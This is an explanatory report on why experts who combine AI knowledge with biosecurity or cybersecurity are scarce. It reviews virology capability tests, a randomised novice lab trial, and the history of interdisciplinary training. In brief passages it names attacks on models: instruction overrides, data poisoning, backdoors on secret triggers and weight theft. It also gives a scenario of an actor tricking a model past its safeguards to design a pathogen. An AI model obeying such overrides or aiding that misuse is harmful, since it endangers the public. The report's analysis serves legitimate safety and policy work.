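# Expertise in both AI and a risk domain such as cybersecurity or biology

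## What dual-domain expertise is and why it is said to be scarce

A person with dual-domain expertise has working knowledge of both artificial intelligence (AI) systems and a risk domain, which is a field such as cybersecurity or biology in which AI could help someone cause serious harm. Some researchers who study AI emergencies argue that governments will need such people because certain questions about AI risk require knowledge of both fields, and that governments will struggle to find them.

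The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl et al., 2026) cites a study in which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology protocols, that is, at working out why a laboratory procedure has gone wrong. Judging whether such answers would help someone in a laboratory takes knowledge of both virology and AI. A virologist can confirm that an answer is right and knows at which steps beginners usually fail, but is poorly placed to judge the test itself. The questions may have been in the model's training data, which would inflate its score, or the testers may have set the model up badly, which would lower it. An AI specialist knows how to look for both faults but cannot tell whether a person with the right answer could carry out the procedure by hand.

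*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and Mathiowetz, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that together model the building of a virus from genetic material. Novices with AI help did not complete the whole workflow significantly more often than those without it, though their success rates were higher on four of the five tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) covers tasks that needed only a computer, where AI help raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Explaining why AI help had a clear effect on the computer tasks but only a faint one in the laboratory takes some knowledge of both AI models and laboratory work.

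### Terms for testing AI

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. The evaluations that matter most for public safety are those of frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given time.

Elicitation is the prompting, tools and set-up that testers use to bring out a model's full ability. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), a paper on how a developer might argue that a model is too weak at hacking to be dangerous, describes the most demanding standard. Testers write careful prompts, give the model tools such as a web browser, add "scaffolding" (software that helps the model work through a task in steps) and train it further on relevant data. These additions can raise a score greatly, so a low score after weak elicitation is poor evidence of safety. Bengio and colleagues note that outside testers have reportedly used scaffolding to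 get more hacking ability out of some models than pre-release tests had found. Good elicitation draws on both fields, because someone has to know which tools a real attacker would use and how to get a model to use them.

Uplift is how much better people do a task with AI than with the other resources they would have used, usually the internet. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids the word as a main label, partly because it presupposes an improvement that the evidence does not always support. Uplift towards a biological weapon is hard to measure directly, because a realistic study could break national security law or the Biological Weapons Convention. Bengio and colleagues describe the usual alternative, a "benign proxy task", in which participants do something similar but harmless, such as growing low-risk bacteria. It takes a biologist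 to judge whether growing a harmless bacterium is a fair stand-in for a step towards a weapon, and AI expertise to judge whether the model would have been as helpful with the real request, which its safeguards might have blocked.

Tacit knowledge is know-how that people learn by practice and find hard to write down. Laboratory work requires a lot of it, and biologists have long considered it one of the obstacles to making a biological weapon that reading alone cannot overcome. Bengio and colleagues write that AI systems can now supply some kinds of tacit knowledge, citing the o3 result as an example. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) treats a similar score more cautiously. Its developers gave their model the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 279 questions on laboratory methods and troubleshooting, and interpret the result as a measure of relevant knowledge "rather than end-to-end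 biological misuse capability". They also left out the 172 questions that require images, which presumably include those closest to a virologist's hands-on work.

### AIxBio, AIxCyber and the meanings of "AI security"

AIxBio is the overlap of AI and biology, including AI's effect on biological weapons risk and on defences against it. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Artificial Intelligence and Biotechnology (AIxBio)* (2025) applies the term to the whole convergence of AI and biotechnology, from protein design to industrial processes, while other writers use it only for AI and biosecurity. The number of experts therefore depends on the definition. A chemist who designs proteins with AI for a drug company works in AIxBio under the broader definition, but may never have thought about how an attacker would obtain or spread a pathogen.

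AIxCyber is the overlap of AI and cybersecurity, and here it mainly means using AI to attack or defend computer systems. Protecting AI systems themselves is a separate job. Attackers can override a model's instructions with malicious inputs, corrupt the information it relies on, or tamper with its training so that it misbehaves on a secret trigger. They can also steal its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Draft guidelines on AI and cybersecurity from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) cover three overlapping areas: securing AI systems, using AI for cyber defence, and thwarting attacks that use AI.

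"AI security" can refer to several kinds of work whose skills only partly overlap. Someone who measures how well a model finds flaws in software has to know how attackers work and how to elicit the model's best performance. Someone who guards model weights has to understand data centres, access controls and how developers train and store models. *AI security*, a guide from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, uses the term for both, as well as for containing AI systems that act against their developers' intentions and verifying international agreements. The guide adds that many jobs with this label are closer to conventional cybersecurity with AI tools. A reported shortage of "AI security" experts may therefore combine shortages of people with quite different skills.

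### The claim

The most explicit statement that dual-domain expertise is scarce is in *Building AI Surge Capacity* (2025), which O'Brien, Williams and colleagues wrote for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Cambridge ERA and the Institute for Law & AI. It is mainly about surge capacity, the US government's ability to bring outside experts into service within days or weeks, and most of it covers hiring rules, security clearances and a proposed reserve corps. One key finding and one paragraph discuss dual-domain expertise.

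The interviewees cited there described people who are world-class in both AI and a second field relevant to a crisis as "exceedingly rare, yet often essential". They are reportedly essential partly because they can act as translators, helping specialists in each field understand those in the other. Without a translator, an AI engineer and a biosecurity officer have to build a shared technical language from nothing, which, according to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, typically takes far longer than a crisis lasts.

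The claim that dual-domain expertise is scarce combines three claims: people who have it are few, they matter, and nobody can train them quickly. Each could be true without the others. A combination of skills can be rare because hardly anyone needs it. A shortage that a six-month course would fix also calls for a different response from one that would take a decade of laboratory work to fix.

### How good the evidence is

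Nobody has counted the people with expertise in both AI and a risk domain. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy interviewed current and former US officials, consulted experts outside government, and used public documents. Its interviewees indicated that even the government has no comprehensive database of its AI security professionals with clearances, and that agencies often cannot see one another's technical capabilities. *America's Military Is Racing to Integrate AI*, from Americans for Responsible Innovation, says that, according to earlier reviews, the defence department cannot reliably identify its own AI-capable staff. Expertise outside government is even harder to map, because companies are reluctant to disclose what expertise they hold and researchers change employers from one quarter to the next. The institute calls any map of this outside talent a "best-guess approximation".

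Some of the details have weaker support than the main claim. A single interviewee said that US cyber agencies have an acute shortage of staff who can manage AIxCyber projects, a job that combines technical skill, an understanding of how the two fields overlap, and project management. The same person described a continuing loss of AIxBio talent from government. The interviewee may well be informed and correct, but this is one person's view of a large bureaucracy.

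The survey also covers only US citizens, since classified work usually requires a clearance that noncitizens cannot get. Most PhD-level AI specialists in the United States were born abroad. Part of the scarcity officials experience could therefore come from the eligibility rule, and a dual-domain expert who isn't a US citizen would not relieve it.

The interviewees spoke of "world-class" ability in two fields, while the report's key finding refers to "deep" knowledge of both. Very few people are world-class in any two demanding fields, so the first claim is close to a truism by the interviewees' standard. It is informative only at a lower standard, such as knowing enough biology to recognize a bad proxy task and enough about AI to recognize weak elicitation. It is unknown how many people meet that lower standard.

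Other organisations have reported similar gaps. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security lists limited workforce expertise at the intersection of AI and biology as one of the field's bottlenecks, along with computing power and good data. The Center is discussing benefits such as new medicines and faster detection of outbreaks, so its claim is better evidence of a general shortage than of a shortage of people who can judge weapons risk. 80,000 Hours addresses the shortage in cybersecurity more directly, writing that the combination of security skills and AI expertise is "relatively rare" even inside frontier AI companies. It gives no figure either, and its guide aims to persuade security professionals to move into the field.

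*What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI*, an analysis of three years of AI safety job advertisements, found that information security is a very important skill set at AI companies. The advertisements came from 80,000 Hours' own job board, so the analysis is not a wholly independent source. The advertisements also don't show how many qualified people applied.

The second claim, that these people matter, is supported by a sensible argument but little direct evidence. *Building AI Surge Capacity* describes seven crises the US government might face. In one, a malicious actor tricks a frontier model into ignoring its safeguards and uses it with biological design tools to create a new pathogen. AI experts then have to trace the pathogen back to particular models and tools, which seems to require knowledge of biology. Yet the paper lists only AI skills for this scenario. The Institute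 for AI Policy and Strategy expects the AI experts to work in teams with biosecurity specialists, and it deliberately examined only the AI side of those teams. We therefore can't tell from the scenario whether one person needs both kinds of knowledge or whether two people who work well together would be enough.

Other proposals would combine the two kinds of expertise within an organisation. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AIxBio = Big Promise + New Risks* calls for national institutes that integrate biosecurity expertise with AI safety skills, which a director could achieve by hiring specialists in each field. The Center for a New American Security (2025) likewise describes a gap between institutions, in which a handful of companies hold most of the technical expertise in advanced AI but the private sector lacks expertise in national security. 80,000 Hours gives a small example of what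 a translator between fields adds. It reports that leaders in AI safety are sometimes unaware that their ideas overlap with existing cybersecurity work, and that a colleague with a security background can save them from reinventing it.

The argument about a shared technical language judges the speed of training against the length of a crisis. If an emergency lasts days or weeks, almost no serious skill can be acquired in time, so the third claim is true but modest. This does not show that training is slow for a university or a government department with several years to prepare. According to 80,000 Hours, most people will find it much easier to pick up the relevant AI knowledge, which is mostly conceptual and open to self-study, than to acquire enough security skill, which takes time and practice. If so, people who already work in security are the quickest source of AIxCyber experts. The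 guide makes no such estimate for biology, where much of the skill is tacit and the practice takes place in a laboratory.

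## How long it takes to learn a second field

How long it takes to learn a second field depends on what a person has to do there. Discussing a virus experiment with virologists takes less knowledge than running one. The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans call the ability to do a field's work and add to it "contributory expertise". They call the ability to discuss a field competently with its experts, without being able to do its work, "interactional expertise". A translator between AI and biology might need contributory expertise in only one of them and interactional expertise in the other. If so, translators should be quicker to train than people who can do the work of both.

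### Learning a field through conversation

*An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins, 2016) describes how Collins, a sociologist, learned about the search for gravitational waves (tiny ripples in space and time). He began interviewing physicists in the field in 1972, as part of his PhD, and held 8 interviews that year and 14 more in 1975 and 1976. His intense contact with the field started only in the mid-1990s. For about the next ten years, he spent more time with these physicists than with any other group, including his fellow sociologists, and travelled to nearly every conference and workshop they held. He learned to talk physics with them over coffee and dinner, but he still could not do a calculation, contribute to a paper or help build the apparatus.

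Collins took part in an imitation game to test his understanding. A gravitational-wave physicist wrote seven technical questions, which Collins and another physicist from the field answered. Nine more gravitational-wave physicists then read both sets of answers without names and tried to identify which set was Collins's. Seven could not tell, and two picked Collins as the real physicist. *Nature* reported the result in 2006, when Collins had known the field for about 34 years and had been immersed in it for roughly ten.

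The test was small, with one opponent and seven questions. The two wrong votes mean little, since two judges guessing at random would both be wrong a quarter of the time. The seven undecided judges are better evidence that Collins could explain the physics as well as a physicist. The result is not evidence that he could do the physicists' work. He claims only that someone like him can make reasonable technical judgments, much as peer reviewers and managers of technical projects do. The test also doesn't show that he needed all ten years, because nobody tested him after two years or five.

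Other imitation games support the idea that he learned through conversation. In *Experiments with interactional expertise* (2006), Collins, Evans and colleagues concluded that people well versed in a group's language cannot be told apart in conversation from those who also share its practice. In one version, colour-blind people answered questions about colour. Collins told Scientific American's *Scientists Know Better Than You* that questioners with normal vision could not pick them out. He attributed this to a lifetime among people who talk about colour. In similar tests, blind people were much better at passing as sighted than sighted people were at passing as blind. Blind people hear sighted people talk all the time, but few sighted people spend much time among blind people.

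Collins ran a more elaborate test of his physics knowledge in 2015, after a decade of less close contact with the field. Nine people answered eight new questions, and several groups marked the shuffled answers out of 32.

| Who answered | Marks from 4 gravitational-wave physicists | Marks from 2 social scientists who knew Collins's work | Marks from 2 other social scientists | Marks from Collins |
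|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 27 | 19 | 23 |
| 3 astronomers and astrophysicists | 19 | 23 | 17 | 13 |
| 2 social scientists who knew Collins's work | 17 | 20 | 19 | 11 |
| Collins | 25 | 27 | 20 | 28 |

The gravitational-wave physicists gave Collins almost as many marks as they gave one another. They gave far fewer to the three astronomers and astrophysicists, who worked in the same department as some of the experts. The best of the three had learned about the subject from seminars, committee papers and popular articles. The sample is tiny, but the scores suggest that scientific training and working near experts are a poor substitute for regular conversation about the subject.

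The two social scientists with no connection to Collins's work gave everyone roughly the same marks. Two physicists from unrelated specialties, whom Collins asked later, were not much better at telling the groups apart. If an agency wants to hire people with expertise in both domains but has no such people on staff, its recruiters may therefore be unable to tell a good candidate from one who only sounds fluent.

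Collins also learned from the test that some of his knowledge was out of date. He thought the physicists had given the wrong answer when asked why a detector might be built underground. His own answer, about the gravitational pull of moving air, had been right ten years earlier, but researchers had since concluded that tiny ripples in the ground were the more serious problem. He believes a short conversation could fill most gaps of this kind.

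Knowledge of whom to trust was harder to regain. In 1996 the physicist Joseph Weber published a paper that looked to outsiders like a major discovery. Collins asked around and found that nobody else in the field had read it, because Weber had lost his credibility. In September 2015, Collins knew only about 20 of the 45 physicists discussing a possible detection by email. He estimates that he would have known 40 a few years earlier. If someone learns AI as a second field, their knowledge probably goes out of date faster, because both the methods and the people change quickly.

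### How physicists and engineers built a shared language for radar

Collins learned to speak the language of a whole field, but groups can also work together by learning only the parts of each other's fields that they need. The historian of science Peter Galison calls the setting for this a trading zone. *Trading with the Enemy* (Galison, 2010) compares it to barter. Two people can swap a salt shaker for a statuette even if the statuette is sacred to one of them and an ornament to the other, because they only have to agree on the swap. Scientists from different fields can likewise agree on how to use a term or a calculation without agreeing on everything it means. Their shared language may begin as a few jargon terms, grow into a pidgin (a simplified mixed language) and in some cases become a full language.

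Galison's main example is the Radiation Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which opened in late 1940 to develop microwave radar. Galison (1999) writes in *What can particle physicists count on?* that the laboratory's physicists and electrical engineers "could barely communicate at first". Each group also had methods that failed when used alone.

Galison (2001) explains in *Pragmatism at War* that the engineers' difficulty was the length of the waves. Shorter waves make radar more accurate, but microwaves are about as long as the parts of an ordinary radio circuit, so wires and capacitors acted as aerials and radiated the energy away. The laboratory had to replace them with hollow copper pipes and boxes, and radio engineers had no way to calculate how these would behave. The physicists had the necessary theory, Maxwell's equations for electric and magnetic fields. They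 first tried to solve the equations in full for each piece of copper, but the shapes were too complicated and the engineers kept changing them.

The solution came from the way engineers designed radios. On paper, they replaced the loudspeaker with an "equivalent circuit", a set of ordinary electrical components that would give the same output for the same input, so they didn't have to calculate how its cardboard would vibrate. Galison's *Trading Zone* describes how the theoretical physicist Julian Schwinger adopted this approach. His group used Maxwell's equations to work out what a copper part did to the microwaves that passed through it, then wrote the result as an equivalent circuit. Engineers could combine this circuit with others by their usual algebra, without solving the field equations. The physicists gave up trying to describe everything that happened inside the copper.

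The laboratory's layout helped because engineers and physicists sat side by side in one room. A former sound engineer from the film company Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer shared a corner with two physicists. One experimental physicist complained that seminars left out the details people needed, while written reports had too many details or went unread. He thought putting people in the same working group spread knowledge much faster.

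By the end of the war, the two professions had worked with each other's methods for nearly five years, and their pidgin had become a new field, microwave physics. This fits the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's argument that a crisis is too short to build a shared language. But the laboratory was producing radar equipment during the war, so the language must have been useful well before it was complete. An emergency team might need only a few agreed terms and procedures, which could take much less time to develop.

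Galison gives another example, closer to the problem of judging a hazard. At Oak Ridge, the plant that separated uranium for the atomic bomb, engineers knew how much of the fissile isotope would start a chain reaction, and they kept less than that in each waste container. The physicist Richard Feynman was alarmed to find that the waste was in a solution containing water. Water slows neutrons down and makes them more likely to split uranium, so a chain reaction could begin with much less material, and some of the containers held nearly enough.

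Over the next months the engineers pressed Feynman for rules that would give the safe amount for different solutions, concentrations and storage shapes. One person who understood the physics and inspected the plant had been enough to find the danger, and the engineers could then use his rules without becoming nuclear physicists. Such rules are quick to teach, but they cover only the situations the expert thought of.

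The radar and uranium cases both come from enormous wartime projects with urgent goals and exceptional scientists. The radar laboratory employed 3,900 people by the end of the war. These successes cannot show how often similar efforts fail. *Large-scale innovative projects as temporary trading zones* extends Galison's idea into a theory of large interdisciplinary projects, but it relies on the same radar laboratory and so adds no independent case.

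### Bioinformatics and the training of a new profession

Bioinformatics, the use of computing to store and analyse biological data, is the nearest precedent for AIxBio. It needed thousands of people who knew both some biology and some computing.

Ranganathan (2005), in *Bioinformatics Education*, writes that the push for formal education in bioinformatics came in 1998 from Russ Altman, who proposed a graduate curriculum. By then, universities and companies had been running short courses and retraining students, faculty and working scientists for almost a decade. Employers must therefore have felt the lack of trained people by about 1990, though it is hard to say who first complained of a shortage.

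Training grants took several more years. According to *The International Society for Computational Biology 10th Anniversary*, in 1996 the US National Institutes of Health, the government's main funder of medical research, had not yet supported any institutional training programme in the field, and no journal had "bioinformatics" in its name. The need was already clear, as laboratories were producing more data than biologists could handle by hand. That year scientists finished sequencing the yeast genome, and a company released the first commercial DNA chip, a device that measures many genes at once.

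Degree programmes in bioinformatics followed around the turn of the century. According to *Bioinformatics in Malaysia*, one Malaysian university introduced an undergraduate course in November 1999. By 2005, qualifications ranged from certificates and diplomas to doctorates, according to Ranganathan. *Fostering bioinformatics education through skill development of professors* reports that the International Society for Computational Biology published curriculum guidelines in 2014.

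On these dates, bioinformatics took about 15 years to get from its first short courses to an established set of degrees, and nearly 25 to get to the society's guidelines. Counting from 1996, when people in the field already saw the need, it took about 9 and 18 years. These are rough estimates of how fast institutions moved. A biologist who took a short course in 1992 could have been doing useful work within months, but training such people in large numbers took longer.

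Even then the shortage continued. *A global perspective on evolving bioinformatics and data science training needs* cites surveys by the Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry, which warned that there had been little progress since 2005 in many of the disciplines its members needed. In 2015 the association still found major gaps in mathematical and computing skills, which made it hard for companies to recruit. The continued shortage doesn't mean that the degree programmes had failed, because demand was growing too. In a 2016 survey, nearly 90% of biology faculty with funding from the US National Science Foundation said they intended to analyse large data sets.

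A lack of teachers was one cause of the delay. When the Malaysian university combined computing with a biology course, it found that few people were qualified to teach the combination. Tastan Bishop, Adebiyi and colleagues (2014), in *Bioinformatics Education*, describe the same difficulty in Africa 15 years later. Skilled bioinformaticians were extremely scarce there, and many universities had nobody who could start a training programme. A field in this position grows slowly at first, because universities need its few experts as teachers while employers are also trying to hire them.

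The fellowships and courses that now teach AIxBio have an easier start because they can recruit bioinformaticians, who already combine computing with biology, as teachers and students. Bioinformaticians usually lack knowledge of frontier models and biosecurity, but this gap is smaller than the one between a laboratory biologist and a programmer in 1990. AIxBio may therefore need less than 15 years, although its experts would face the same choice between teaching and better-paid work.

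### Why academic careers discourage a second field

Researchers who could learn a second field may still have good reasons not to. One is that proposals combining distant fields are less likely to win grants. Bromham, Dinnage and Hua (2016), in *Interdisciplinary research has consistently lower funding success*, examined all 18,476 proposals submitted to the Australian Research Council's Discovery Programme from 2010 to 2014, including the rejected ones.

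Each applicant chose from 1,238 codes for fields of research and gave the percentage of the project that belonged to each chosen field. Bromham and colleagues turned these answers into a score between 0 and 1, using a formula that ecologists use to measure biodiversity. A proposal in a single field scores 0. The score is higher when the work is split evenly between fields and when those fields are distantly related, so a project joining biology and art scores higher than one joining biochemistry and genetics.

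Proposals with higher scores had less success. In the fitted model, the natural logarithm of the odds of funding falls by 0.40 as the score goes from 0 to 1:

log(p / (1 − p)) = −1.355 − 0.403 × score

Here p is the probability of funding. The formula gives a success rate of about 20.5% for a proposal in a single field and 14.7% for one at the top of the interdisciplinarity scale, which makes theEOF latter more than a quarter less likely to be funded. The difference would be smaller for a typical mixed proposal. The pattern held in nearly all fields of research, and it remained when Bromham and colleagues allowed for the applicants' institutions and the number of investigators.

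Bromham and colleagues mention two possible explanations for this, but they had no independent measure of proposal quality to separate them. Reviewers may mark down mixed proposals because they cannot judge every part. The proposals may also be weaker on average, because combining fields takes time and can leave a project without a clear focus. Either way, the lower chance of a grant is discouraging for someone deciding whether to learn a second field.

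Interdisciplinary scientists also publish less. *The Perks and Perils of Interdisciplinary Research* (Leahey, 2018) summarises a 2017 study by Erin Leahey, Christine Beckman and Taryn Stanko of 854 scientists at 52 US research centres that work with industry, and about 32,000 of their articles. The researchers scored each article from 0 to 1 by how many fields its references came from and how far apart those fields were. A rise of 0.10 in a scientist's score was associated with 9.6% fewer articles over a career but 6.2% more citations. Individual scientists also published less in years when their work was more interdisciplinary, so differences between fast and slow writers don't fully explain the result.

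Leahey and her co-authors found that scientists published less only when the fields they combined were far apart. When they ignored distance and just counted the fields in each scientist's references, scientists who drew on more fields published more. If this applies to AI, adding machine learning to cybersecurity should reduce a researcher's output less than adding it to laboratory biology, because machine learning and cybersecurity are both kinds of computing.

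Leahey attributes the lower output to the difficulty people from different fields have in working together. Scientists who kept the same collaborators lost less output. In a small survey, members of more interdisciplinary teams reported less clear communication, though the differences were not statistically significant by the usual standard. She found little sign that journals were to blame. Among 711 articles at two journals, interdisciplinary papers spent no longer in review than others. This seems to count against reviewer bias, but the finding may not apply to grant panels, which have to compare proposals from many fields, while a journal can choose new reviewers for each paper.

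The gain in citations is less certain than the loss of output. Interdisciplinary scientists had more highly cited papers but also more that hardly anyone cited, so a young researcher could easily end up with fewer papers and none that is highly cited. Bromham and colleagues note that some studies of long-term impact found a benefit and others found none. The 2017 study also included only published scientists working at a research centre, so it missed anyone who tried to combine two fields and left research. Combining fields may therefore hurt careers more than the study shows.

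Leahey and David McBee also interviewed 18 scholars in literature, history and philosophy who had won a year-long fellowship to train in a second discipline. Sixteen mentioned the extra mental effort, 14 said the work took more time, and 8 said they had published less as a result. One philosopher who taught himself a branch of mathematics said his publication record looked as if he had gone into a coma. A historian who had studied theology said she could now convey what was happening in the field but would not publish in its journals, which is close to Collins's description of interactional expertise. Only 3 complained about research funds, while 11 felt that colleagues or administrators gave them too little support.

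These setbacks affect people whose careers depend on papers and grants. A security engineer at an AI company needs neither, and may earn more by learning a second field. In universities, people with permanent jobs can best withstand the setbacks. All 18 scholars had tenure before they began, so a gap in their publications could slow their promotion but not end their careers. A doctoral student in virology who spends two years learning about AI models doesn't have the protection of tenure.

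## Testing what AI adds in biology

One job for people who know both AI and biology is to test whether a model that answers biology questions well can also help someone in a laboratory. Researchers have studied this with a written test for models and virologists, and a trial in which novices did laboratory work. In November 2026, another team reread the novices' conversations with the models and reached a different explanation for why so few novices had succeeded.

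### A written test of laboratory know-how

SecureBio, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, published the Virology Capabilities Test in 2025. It has 322 questions, many with a picture. A typical question describes an experiment that has gone wrong, lists what the scientist did and asks for the cause. Richard Moulange, who works on AI and biosecurity policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told 80,000 Hours that virologists wrote the questions and put them through several rounds of review. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, the test excludes explicitly hazardous material, so it covers skills that a vaccine researcher would need as much as a weapon maker would.

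SecureBio focused on failed experiments because it wanted to know whether models had some of the tacit knowledge that biologists use in the lab. Biologists had long seen the need for such knowledge as an obstacle to making a weapon.

The test covers only part of this knowledge. Moulange accepts that written questions can't test manual skills, such as holding a pipette. The questions also cover only know-how that a virologist could put into words, and some of this may have been "tacit" only because nobody had published it.

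A question may offer ten answers, of which between one and five are right, and a candidate must pick exactly the right set to get the mark. Ten options allow 637 such sets, so guessing rarely works. But a virologist who spots three causes out of four also gets no mark, even though that might be enough to rescue a real experiment. A low score therefore doesn't prove that the experts couldn't have helped in the lab.

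SecureBio otherwise made the test as easy as it could for the experts. It asked what kinds of laboratory work they did and whether they had a working knowledge of each, specialised in it or were expert in it, then gave them only questions about the kinds in which they claimed expertise. They could also use the internet, according to *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026), a survey of AI reasoning models across the sciences. The experts scored 22.1% on average, while OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8% and outperformed 94% of them.

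The 94% is the share of the experts tested whom o3 outscored. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* puts the number of experts at three dozen, so o3 did better than about 34 of them. It still got more than half of the questions wrong. Such a model can be useful to a virologist, who can throw out its bad suggestions, but a beginner may not know which ones are bad.

Scores have risen since then. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) reports about 30% for a 2024 model and about 52% for a 2026 model. In May 2026 the Hindustan Times reported that the latest models scored 55% to 61%, which it described as on a par with teams of top virologists. But Moulange says the best human teams scored only about 40%, so it is unclear how far the models are ahead of such teams.

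SecureBio released a second version of the test in July 2026, and scores on it aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones. The Beam developers report that their model is among the strongest on the new version's text questions. They also ran a related test of 100 text questions about human pathogens. All 13 models they compared scored between 48.3% and 61%, while human experts scored 31%.

After these results, AI companies could no longer rely on the argument that a model scoring below experts on such tests was unlikely to add much danger. But a score above the experts' does not show that anyone can turn the answers into laboratory work. In an essay for METR (2026), a group that tests AI models, a researcher who co-wrote the novice trial's paper makes this point and gives it as a reason for running trials with people.

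### The trial with novices

Hong and colleagues ran their trial with Active Site, a research non-profit also in Cambridge. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. A statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. They had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

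The participants received safety training but no other laboratory instruction. They were given a goal for each task and had to find a method, choose the materials and do the work themselves. The scientists who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from. Participants with AI could use the leading models of mid-2025 from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Removing the filters avoided one problem with harmless stand-in tasks, because the trial measured the models' abilities rather than their refusals.

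The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus that cannot reproduce by itself. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but because so few people succeeded, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is consistent with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it.

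Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rate for each task:

| Task | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% |

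None of these differences is statistically significant. The difference for growing cells comes closest, and people with AI also succeeded at that task about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI group did better on 21 of them.

Hong and colleagues then pooled the tasks in a Bayesian model that accounts for differences in task difficulty and participant ability. The model estimates that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all. They had registered the main comparison in advance, but added this analysis because so few people had completed the tasks, so it deserves less weight.

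The trial was too small to detect a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. In a separate survey, subject experts and skilled forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. The actual rates were so low that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The lack of a significant difference is therefore only weak evidence that AI made no difference.

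It is stronger evidence against a very large effect. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, define uplift as a ratio:

U = performance with AI / performance without AI

They recommend that researchers decide in advance what value of U would be worrying, and give 5 as an example. The pooled estimate makes a fivefold gain on a typical task very unlikely for novices using mid-2025 models, but a smaller gain could matter if enough people tried.

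It was also unclear how well the participants had used the models. All had taken a four-hour course in using AI, but 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, even though a model might have spotted a problem in a photograph of their cells. People who used AI more were no better at growing cells. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, people with AI became somewhat less confident in it, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

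Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next, and that good prompting may take more than four hours to learn. The success rates can't distinguish between these explanations or show how often the models' advice caused a failure.

The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. The METR essay argues that talent, "especially excellent ops", limits such trials more than money does. Ops (operations) includes piloting the tasks, getting ethical approval and recruiting participants. These people were hard to find, but not all of them needed to be experts in both AI and biology.

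AI companies also usually have only a few days to a few weeks between the end of training and a planned release. Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. The essay proposes running trials about every six months and using them to check the quicker written tests. This would work only if a company can still tighten a model's safeguards after release.

### What the transcripts showed

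*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues, 2026) reports what researchers from SecureBio and RAND, an American think tank, found in the trial's records. They began with a part of the DNA task that needs no manual skill. Before starting lab work, participants had to choose pieces of DNA that would fit together and a suitable way to join them. A model with the right information should be able to help a lot with this.

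In the trial's original count, 60 people in the AI group requested materials, and 56 of them requested the right ones. Only 12 of those 56 went on to make the assigned DNA. The other 44 seemed to have started with the right materials and then failed at the lab work, which suggested that lack of practice was the main obstacle.

Rodriguez and colleagues found that many of the 56 had requested several pieces of DNA, including the right ones. Participants recorded in their notebooks which pieces they used. In their last attempts, 27 of the 60 used the wrong pieces and another 4 used the right pieces with the wrong method, which left 29 with a plan that could have worked. Of those 29, 17 failed at the bench and 12 succeeded, so the success rate at the bench was 41%, instead of 21% (12 out of 56).

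The transcripts showed that the models had often given wrong advice. Hong and colleagues had already written that models frequently produced incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and Joe Torres, a senior author of the trial, told the Hindustan Times that they would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". The recount adds an estimate of how many people started lab work with a plan that could not succeed.

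The 41% may overstate what everyone could have achieved. People who chose the right pieces may also have been more careful in the lab, so the other 31 might have failed even with a correct plan. The recount covers only the AI group and one of the five tasks, so it cannot show whether AI users chose better or worse than people with only the internet. SecureBio also wrote the Virology Capabilities Test and has an interest in showing that a high score on it matters in practice.

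Much of this work needed a biologist, but not one who knew anything about AI models. The biologist had to know which pieces of DNA fit together, realise that a request containing extra pieces did not prove that the participant had understood the task, and work out from a beginner's notebook what the person had done.

Working out why the models had given bad advice required someone who understood elicitation. A model may fail because it can't do the task or because the user left out something it needed. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer made several of the serious mistakes, and that the mid-2025 models performed much worse than the newer ones when prompts were poor. Such comparisons are fair only if the tester knows how the wording, attached files and settings affect each model's answer.

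Choosing which prompts to test required knowledge of both AI and biology. A biologist would probably write a precise question and attach the relevant sequences, which would show how well the model helps another biologist. An AI specialist could write vague prompts, but might not know which misunderstandings are typical of beginners or whether a fluent reply was sound. The transcripts made the choice easier because they contained real beginners' questions. The post has four authors, and no one person needed to have both kinds of knowledge.

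The miscount may have been due more to the amount of reading required than to missing expertise. The trial's advisers included virologists and biosecurity specialists, who could have seen the problem by comparing the requests with the notebooks, but this would have meant reading eight weeks of records from dozens of people. The METR essay mentions the difficulty of searching hundreds of pages for wrong advice as a problem future trials will have to solve.

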